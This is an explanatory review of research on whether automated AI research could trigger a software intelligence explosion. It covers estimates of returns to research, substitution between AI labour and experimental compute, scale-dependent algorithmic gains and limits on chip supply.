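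The estimate of r is sensitive to how fast efficiency grows. Threefold growth a year would give an r of about 1.3, and tenfold growth about 2.7.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It puts the chance that progress at first accelerates at about 60%. This percentage follows from the range, because Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, and 58% of the distance from 0.4 to 3.6 on that scale lies above 1. The 60% is therefore a measure of their uncertainty, not additional evidence that progress will accelerate.

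| Estimate | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US productivity | 0.32 | Not given |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, before allowing for fixed hardware | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, after allowing for fixed hardware | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
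| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | AI inference efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

### Who counts as a researcher?

An error in the estimated growth of research effort changes r as much as an error in the estimated growth of efficiency. Measuring effort by counting papers on language models leaves out relevant work from other fields. For example, the transformer relies on residual connections, which pass information around layers of a network. Those connections owe a lot to research on computer vision. Counting every vision paper would not fix this, because most of them have nothing to do with language models.

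Leaving some researchers out of the count affects the estimate of r only if their numbers grew at a different rate from those counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, counting only company staff would overestimate the growth of research effort and underestimate r. But academics rarely have the compute to test their ideas at the scale of the largest models, so their work may contribute less to progress on those models.

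Some of the fitted values are also strange. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results across the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them partly to sparse data. They hope the ratio of the exponents is about right even if the individual exponents are not.

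Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. If r stays at their value of about 1.4 but λ is 0.6, the same calculation gives about three years.

### Computing power grew too

The most serious objection is that AI companies hired more people and also bought far more chips, which let them run more and larger experiments. An estimate that credits all progress to researchers will therefore exaggerate what extra researchers can do on their own.

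Ho and Whitfill examine this with figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models grew about threefold. In natural logarithms, these growth rates are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. If the efficiency gains were credited to staff alone, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3.

To credit both inputs, Ho and Whitfill weight each by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, raises this to about 75%. They use a figure in the middle, about two-thirds:

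r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is already slightly below the threshold, and holding hardware fixed lowers it further. After full automation on fixed hardware, only labour grows. If labour has a weight of one-third, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by 2^(1/3), or about 26%. Testing whether progress accelerates therefore requires dividing r by three, which gives 0.32.

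Ho and Whitfill apply the same division to their other estimates. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one for vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, just above 1. With OpenAI's growth in staff and compute, efficiency would have to improve about thirtyfold a year for progress to accelerate without more chips. The only estimates of algorithmic progress that high are the fastest ones for developers catching up with the frontier.

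Tadepalli's estimate is open to the same objection, because it counts only staff as research effort and the underlying model leaves out compute for experiments by design.

Eth and Davidson accept that fixed hardware would lower r, and cut their estimate from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. They divide by two instead of three, and start from a higher estimate. They argue that compute would limit progress less than its past share of spending implies. As algorithms become more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also learn more from each experiment by catching mistakes beforehand and stopping unpromising runs early.

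Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a deduction for fixed compute. It is still twice Ho and Whitfill's reduced figure for language models, partly because Davidson and Houlden raise their estimate to account for AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Ho and Whitfill regard the effect of intelligence as unknown. Smarter researchers might contribute far more than the same number of less intelligent ones. But intelligence may also have risen much more slowly than effective compute, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

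Dividing by three relies on a company's budget, which shows how valuable compute and people are in today's proportions, with thousands of researchers and a great many chips. The budget is weak evidence of their value in a company with millions of AI researchers and the same chips. There, the deduction could be much smaller or much larger, depending on how well labour can replace compute. Even so, the published estimates above 1 that attribute progress to labour alone do not show that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware.

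### Why progress cannot accelerate forever

If r stays above 1, the equation has the absurd consequence that efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date. In the worked example, infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 months at r = 1.2, and into just over four months at r = 3. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The equation could still describe a long stretch of progress before it breaks down, as exponential growth describes the early spread of an epidemic.

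Ord traces the problem to the assumption that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. But an AI system has to find an improvement, test it and perhaps train a successor before anyone benefits. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds of improvement can happen before any given date, so efficiency stays finite however large the gain in each round.

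Efficiency can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Halving it each round, as in Yudkowsky's version of Good's argument, is fast enough. Cutting it to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original length is too slow, because those fractions add up without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential for a while, which is enough for an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense.

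Training runs take time, which slows progress. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could finish the next run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. Developers could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, though they consider the question open.

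Ho and Whitfill also point out that the equation has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, which implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, and it may fail badly when the workforce grows a thousandfold. This casts more doubt on the fastest scenarios than on the slow ones. If efficiency doubled every two and a half days, as it eventually does at r = 3, researchers would have little time to run a large experiment between doublings.

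There must also be a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. As algorithms approach it, r has to fall, and at the limit r is zero because further research achieves nothing. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this limit just above human level. Humans were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, which does not suggest that they are close to the most intelligent possible. The first AI able to automate AI research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which leaves room for algorithms to improve.

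Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limit on efficiency is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (20 to 53 doublings) above the first fully automated AI researchers. About four of those orders of magnitude would come from learning as efficiently as people do, and the rest involves a lot of guesswork. They assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit.

In Davidson and Houlden's central case, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, so progress accelerates for only the first three to nine doublings and then slows down. With λ at 0.6, as in the worked example, the pace would peak less than 50% above its level just after full automation. For the pace to rise many times over on fixed hardware, r would have to start well above 1.2 or fall much later than they assume. They acknowledge that their rule for r's decline could be wrong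 in either direction.

If full automation came later, developers would have more chips, but people would already have found more of the possible improvements, so r would be less likely to still be above 1.

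## Can more AI researchers make up for a fixed supply of computing power?

Most estimates of r above 1 attribute progress to researchers alone, so they don't show whether a much larger workforce could do much with the same chips. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, the researchers would think of ideas much faster than they could test them, and most of the ideas would soon be waiting for computing time.

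Researchers could get more out of the chips by planning experiments carefully, but only up to a point. Sceptics expect progress to slow after that because ideas get harder to find, so each gain takes more experiments than the last, while the chips can run only a limited number. Tom Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and takes it seriously, but he doesn't accept it.

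In the most extreme version, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assumed this when they forecast the effect of slower growth in compute, because it was plausible and made their model simpler. Taken literally, the assumption means that a million extra AI researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress.

### A formula for substitution

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

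E = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

E is research effort, as in the law of motion. K is experimental compute and L is labour, each scaled to equal 1 at today's level. The weight α measures how much compute matters relative to labour at those levels. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, E = K^α · L^(1−α).

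At σ = 1, each doubling of labour raises research effort by the same percentage. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and effort approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ).

Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays fixed, and labour grows a thousandfold. If ρ is −0.2, then 1,000^−0.2 is about 0.25, and the bracket comes to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.63. Raising that to the power of −5 gives effort about 10 times today's level. With infinite labour, the bracket would be 0.5 and effort would be 32 times today's level. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

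| σ | ρ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The rows are fairly close together at ten times the labour, so we can learn little from small increases in labour about the effect of a huge one. The ceilings also depend on the weights. Ho and Whitfill put the weight of compute at about two-thirds, which lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 8.

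These are multiples of research effort. The pace of progress rises by the same multiples if researchers never duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, a tenfold increase in effort makes progress only about four times faster.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how self-sustaining acceleration depends on σ and r. If σ is above 1, AI labour can replace the missing compute, and progress accelerates as long as r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour has to be above 1. Ho and Whitfill assumed this second case when they divided their estimates of r by three.

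If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Even with σ below 1, though, progress could speed up a lot before research effort stops growing.

### Evidence from AI companies' spending

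Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They assume that each company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, such a company will use more compute for each employee, and how much more depends on σ:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages rose 10% relative to the price of compute, a company would use about 21% more compute per employee at σ = 2, and about 5% more at σ = 0.5.

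Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies have bought much more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when they allow for uncertainty in the data. If labour and compute have equal weights, a thousand times the labour with the same compute would raise research effort about 330-fold.

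Whitfill and Wu got that result by assuming that an experiment needs no more compute now than in 2014. But the largest models are now far larger, and experiments may have to grow with them. They therefore repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They measured this by dividing research compute by training compute.

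The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have spent a growing share of their research money on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't replace experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

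So the same 27 observations, one per company per year, support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either. The data for raw compute are better, but adding training compute to the equation completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the raw-compute version were right. This counts against that version but doesn't show that the other one is right.

They also checked how much the answers depend on the choice of data and method:

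| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for a hidden common cause | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The raw-compute estimate is less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call these results qualitatively similar. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, which is below the threshold. From 2020 onwards, its standard error is 0.67, which is too large to rule out a σ of 1.

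The near-frontier estimates agree more closely, but they all rest on one doubtful assumption. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit they report is weak evidence for the model.

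The other data are rough too. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The method implies that OpenAI used about $30 million worth of research compute over 2023 and 2024, although the company budgeted $1 billion for 2024 alone. Such an error doesn't matter if it is equally large every year, but nobody knows whether it is.

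A more basic problem is that companies may not choose their inputs as freely as assumed in the model. A fast-growing company may be unable to hire all the researchers it wants at the going wage, and this shortage would look like a preference for compute in the estimates. Researchers may also have become better at using large amounts of compute, which could raise both their wages and the compute each one gets. The local-wage correction is meant to deal with this last possibility.

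### Do experiments have to stay large?

One of Davidson's replies to the sceptics is that better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments on models of a given capability. In the CES function, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is. If better algorithms cut the computing power each experiment needs as fast as they cut what each AI researcher needs, the ceiling rises along with efficiency, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. The argument then depends less on σ than on whether experiments really do come to need less computing power.

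More researchers may not make up for a fixed supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, says that better software might do little to reduce the compute that experiments need. It also says that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms.

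Sceptics can also argue that experiments on older models, though they take little computing power, are not very useful. If experiments are useful only when they are large enough relative to the largest training run, more efficient algorithms don't help, because the largest run benefits from them just as much. A company with enough computing power for a hundred runs at 1% of the size of its best model will still have enough for only a hundred after algorithms improve. It could run more only if it let its largest models stop growing.

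Davidson answers first that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. Second, over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If the need for these experiments were a serious bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

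This historical argument depends on companies having increased their largest training runs faster than their total computing power, which nobody has established. A reader commenting on the forum version of Davidson's article, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that a company can increase its spending on models and on experiments together. If it spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million, it can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size. Davidson thinks the largest runs have grown faster, and that OpenAI's biggest runs in 2015 used much less than a tenth of its chips, but he isn't confident about this.

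Researchers at AI companies disagree about how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which reports interviews with them, attributes the uncertainty to algorithms that work at large scale but not at small scale. It also lists ways to waste less compute, such as removing subtle bugs, designing better experiments and analysing the results faster. These could raise the number of useful experiments even if their size can't shrink, but the gain is limited by how much compute is being wasted.

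### How much can be learned from other industries?

Without good data from AI, sceptics have borrowed estimates of σ from the rest of the economy. Davidson quotes an article by Epoch AI that uses a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing, from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval. Epoch AI concludes that this would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Davidson is not sure how Epoch AI got the tenfold figure, but with equal weights, a σ of about 0.7 implies that progress could never become more than about six times faster.

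Other estimates from the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15 (σ between 0.45 and 0.87). With equal weights, the highest possible pace would be about 2 to 100 times today's.

Davidson gives several reasons why these numbers may not apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by a factor of thousands or more. Nobody has tested whether a CES function holds over such a range. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, while a washing-machine factory has no similar option.

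Most of the estimates also cover short periods. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, they get in each other's way until managers have had time to reorganise production. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is why σ is close to 1 over the long run. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. But some of the reorganisation would need experiments, for example to find out which small tests predict large-scale results, and those experiments would use the same scarce chips.

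Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems doing research might also be smarter and faster than human researchers. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. This suggests that talent can make up for a lot of missing compute, although the evidence is only eight people's guesses.

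Davidson also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low, because trillions of superintelligent researchers would surely make progress more than ten times faster. That would rule out a ρ below about −0.3. The argument rests on Davidson's own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what unlimited labour could achieve. It won't persuade anyone who already thinks compute is the bottleneck, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could say the maximum speed really is low.

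Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues against low values of σ in comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Greenblatt notes that the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If neither could replace the other, labour should by now be so scarce that more chips would hardly help, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, which they are not.

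Whitfill replied that the price of compute had also fallen by orders of magnitude relative to wages, so a rising ratio of compute to labour does not by itself show that σ is high. Estimating σ requires comparing the change in the ratio with the change in prices, as Whitfill and Wu later tried to do. Davidson accepted Greenblatt's argument against a low σ for raw compute, but thought it much weaker if the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown by orders of magnitude.

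Greenblatt's other argument is a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose employees think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would probably make much slower progress than OpenAI, perhaps ten times slower. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who thinks a company with fewer researchers and less time would fall far behind should also expect one with many automated researchers to move far ahead. It would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped being useful at exactly the level of today's staff.

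The coincidence may be less strange because, as Davidson notes, the slow company would have more chips than its employees could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. This suggests that compute is much closer to limiting real companies than the imaginary one. But even the slow company could use extra chips to search automatically through thousands of designs, so Davidson still thinks the thought experiment is probably the best argument against a tight bottleneck.

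Davidson thinks that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages. With ten times the labour, the two ends of that range give nearly the same result. With a thousand times the labour, research effort rises about 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if ρ is 0, a large difference in pace.

Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, one of the best-known sceptics, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's forecast has a deadline and allows for more chips, so it isn't directly comparable with Davidson's,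 but he is evidently not certain that compute or anything else will prevent an explosion.

### Greenblatt's rule

Some forecasters use a simple rule instead of a full CES function. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, also by Greenblatt, proposes this one for moderate changes:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the existing staff work. The exponents add up to 1 because if everyone worked twice as fast and had twice the experimental compute, research would go twice as fast. The rule is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes a σ of 1.

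The split between the exponents is a judgement, and Greenblatt gives no derivation for 0.55 and 0.45. An earlier version of the rule used 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for compute, which Greenblatt based on guesses and a few poll answers. These suggested that researchers with a tenth of the compute would get results about 2.5 times more slowly, which gives a compute exponent of 0.4 because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. Greenblatt considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

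If AI made a company's staff work four times as fast, algorithms would improve about 2.1 times as fast under this rule. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs. Only the algorithmic part speeds up, so overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. To double the overall pace, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast. If the labour exponent were 0.3 instead, staff working four times as fast would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, and with an exponent of 0.7 it would be about 2.1 times as fast.

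*My picture of the present in AI* gives a smaller example, in which AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gap is larger there because engineering is only part of the labour.

Greenblatt trusts the rule only for increases in labour of less than about 30-fold. At 30 times the labour, the rule gives a 6.5-fold increase in pace, while a CES function with equal weights gives about 4-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 3-fold at ρ = −0.4. Full automation might raise labour by much more than 30 times. Most of that increase would come from running many copies in parallel, which Greenblatt considers much less useful than speeding up the same number of researchers.

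The labour exponent also affects whether progress accelerates. With an exponent of 0.55, r has to be above about 1.8 for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of one-third, r has to be above 3. Their estimate of 1.89 for language models is just high enough in the first case and much too low in the second. So people who agree that σ is 1 and accept the same value of r could still disagree about whether progress would accelerate. The first exponent comes from Greenblatt's judgement and the second from OpenAI's budget, and neither has been measured in an experiment.

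### Proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical analysis of existing data will reveal little more, and that researchers should run experiments. They propose, among other things, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

To measure σ, such a trial would have to vary labour as well as compute. If σ is 1, ten times the labour raises output about 3.2-fold, however much compute a team has. If ρ is −0.4, it raises output about 2.4-fold for a team with the normal amount of compute, but only 1.6-fold for a team with a tenth as much. A trial that varied only compute would show how much compute matters today, but not whether extra researchers could replace it.

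Another proposal is to develop algorithms on small models and test them on larger and larger ones. If most of them still work, researchers can test many more ideas on the same chips by running small experiments. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much progress comes from better data, because they would think an explosion less likely if data were the main source.

They don't expect these experiments to settle everything. Testing an algorithm at the scale of the largest models takes a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford. A trial with ten times the usual labour would also provide little evidence about the effect of a thousand times as much, since the CES results are still close together at ten times.

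METR (2026) has since estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun where contestants race to match GPT-2 costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR also spent more than $10,000 on preliminary runs in which AI agents worked on the same problem. These figures help to put a price on progress from human and AI labour, but they don't measure how well labour can replace compute.

AI companies may already have much of the relevant evidence, because they know which ideas worked in small experiments but failed in large ones. James Tillman and Davidson's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026) discusses why the companies haven't released the data that could settle these questions, and the case for making it public.

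## Would algorithms keep improving if computing power stopped growing?

A fixed supply of chips would limit both the number of experiments a company could run and the size of the models it could train. Some algorithmic improvements help only in large models. If most improvements are like that, algorithmic progress would slow once training runs stopped growing, however many AI researchers were looking for new ideas.

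### Savings that grow with scale

An improvement is scale-independent if it cuts the compute needed by the same factor in small and large models. It is scale-dependent if the factor changes with the size of the training run. Suppose a new design saves nothing on a training run of one unit of compute, but the saving doubles each time the run gets ten times larger:

| Compute with the old design | Compute with the new design for the same result | Saving |
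|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 10 | 5 | 2-fold |
| 100 | 25 | 4-fold |
| 1,000 | 125 | 8-fold |

A researcher who tested the design with one unit of compute would see no reason to keep it, but a company that had been using 1,000 units could get the same result with an eighth as much.

Suppose a company adopts the design at one unit and moves down one row of the table each year. The design's efficiency relative to the old one doubles each year for three years. In the data this looks like steady algorithmic progress, although researchers made only one discovery. If the company had stayed at one unit, it would have gained no efficiency.

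### Where the measured gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether this explains the estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language models. They began with ablation experiments on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. In each experiment, they replaced one part of the model with an older version and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

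Most of the changes tested made little difference. The largest gains were 1.87-fold, from a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network within a stable range, and 1.67-fold, from a better optimiser. A newer method of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) gave a 1.17-fold gain.

The gains also overlap. Multiplied together with the gain from replacing an older design called the LSTM, they predict a 21.7-fold improvement, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T because it doesn't fit the other parts, so the test could exaggerate how much the modern engine contributed.

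Three other changes were hard to test: better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Adding published estimates for these brings the small-scale total to about 76-fold, which is still only about 1/290 of 22,000-fold.

To look for the missing gains, they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how quickly loss fell as compute increased. An LSTM reads text in order, carrying forward a summary of what it has read. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale, roughly as in the example above. When they undid four later improvements to the transformer at once, loss still fell at almost the same rate as compute increased,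 so the benefit of those improvements doesn't seem to depend on scale.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. The "Chinchilla" study in 2022 found that developers should increase model size and training text equally. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws to calculate the benefit, assuming that developers followed the first rule and then switched to the second. They acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many models followed.

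A typical notable model in 2023, though not one of the very largest, used about 10²² calculations. Extrapolated to that level, the gain is 352-fold from the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule, and 2.6-fold from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the first two, which depend on the amount of compute, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times larger, and better data or many small innovations might explain the difference.

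Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result, for pretraining alone, as efficiency growing about 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Efficiency therefore doubles about every 20 months in small models and every nine months in large ones. The latest version of the paper implies slower growth, about 1.3-fold and 2.1-fold a year. On those figures, better algorithms contributed less to the smallest models over a decade than better hardware did.

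The frontier figures are extrapolated to a training run of 10²² calculations, which is tens of thousands of times larger than any in the experiments. If the difference between the two scaling exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Little research exists on how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned one might have performed better. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more secure than the 3,360-fold total.

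Gundlach and colleagues may even have underestimated how much algorithmic progress depends on scale, because they counted mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other estimates, one of a 7-fold gain at 10²² calculations and one of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. These estimates disagree about the size of the gain, but both come from work that found it grows with compute.

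Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same algorithm. The series appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year relative to LSTMs, but shows no progress relative to ordinary transformers. This is because the researchers assume that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size.

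### What this means for research on fixed hardware

Estimates of the returns to research (r) come from years in which training runs grew quickly. If algorithmic efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, its logarithmic growth rate would fall by more than half, and r would fall in the same proportion. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to about 0.84, before any deduction for a shortage of experimental compute.

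That deduction is probably too large, because the 1.5-fold rate describes progress in small models, and a company whose hardware stopped growing would still train very large ones. If developers had always had 2023 levels of compute, switching from LSTMs to transformers would have given them the 352-fold gain at once. With fixed hardware, the gains from existing methods stop growing, but a new method can still bring a large gain at the scale a company has already reached.

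Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show how progress could nevertheless stop:

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose that with training compute fixed at 100, raising algorithmic efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing until compute grows too. Millions of AI researchers could then quickly reach the point where better algorithms don't help without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that this is the true relationship between compute, algorithms and capability.

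They also suggest that cause and effect might run the other way. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building larger models every year. If they expected to have the same chips for a long time, they would look for methods that work well on those chips. Economists call this directed technical change. Academic researchers already do it to some extent because they can't afford large training runs.

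The GPT-2 speedrun is some evidence that algorithms would keep improving without growth in computing power, because its gains of about 2.5-fold a year on a small model match the estimated rate for frontier models. But part of the gains comes from faster arithmetic, and contestants can borrow methods that others developed for larger models.

Scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely. According to Forethought, each increase in compute may make new improvements possible that were useless or invisible in smaller models. Past progress on fixed compute would then be a poor guide to what AI researchers could find with many more chips. This would also weaken the argument that a later start leaves fewer improvements to find, because more of them would have become worthwhile in the meantime. This is speculative, since nobody can count discoveries that require larger models than anyone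 has trained.

None of these measurements covers training models to reason through problems, which has driven much of the recent progress. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably also works better at large scale. The training reinforces successful attempts, so a small model that almost never solves a problem has little to learn from. Forethought adds that no public experiment has measured how the gain from this training changes with compute.

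Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that algorithms might improve much more slowly if training runs could not grow, but counts METR's statement that there are "no foreseeable bottlenecks" as evidence against this. That evidence is weak while companies keep adding chips, because a bottleneck that appears only when compute stops growing would not have shown up yet.

### How long can the chip supply keep growing?

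The supply of computing power is growing fast for now. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that the total capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Training compute has grown even faster, by four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The largest training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely, so their growth must eventually slow to match it unless companies keep making the runs longer.

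Money is one limit on growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as the risk that "we run out of GDP". If each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing every year, increasing capacity 3.3-fold each year requires spending to grow about 2.2-fold each year. At that rate, spending that started at 1% of the world economy would reach about half of it in five years if the economy did not grow.

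Chips also need electricity and data centres. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. New chip factories also take years to build. More money for AI companies may therefore raise chip prices before it raises the number of chips.

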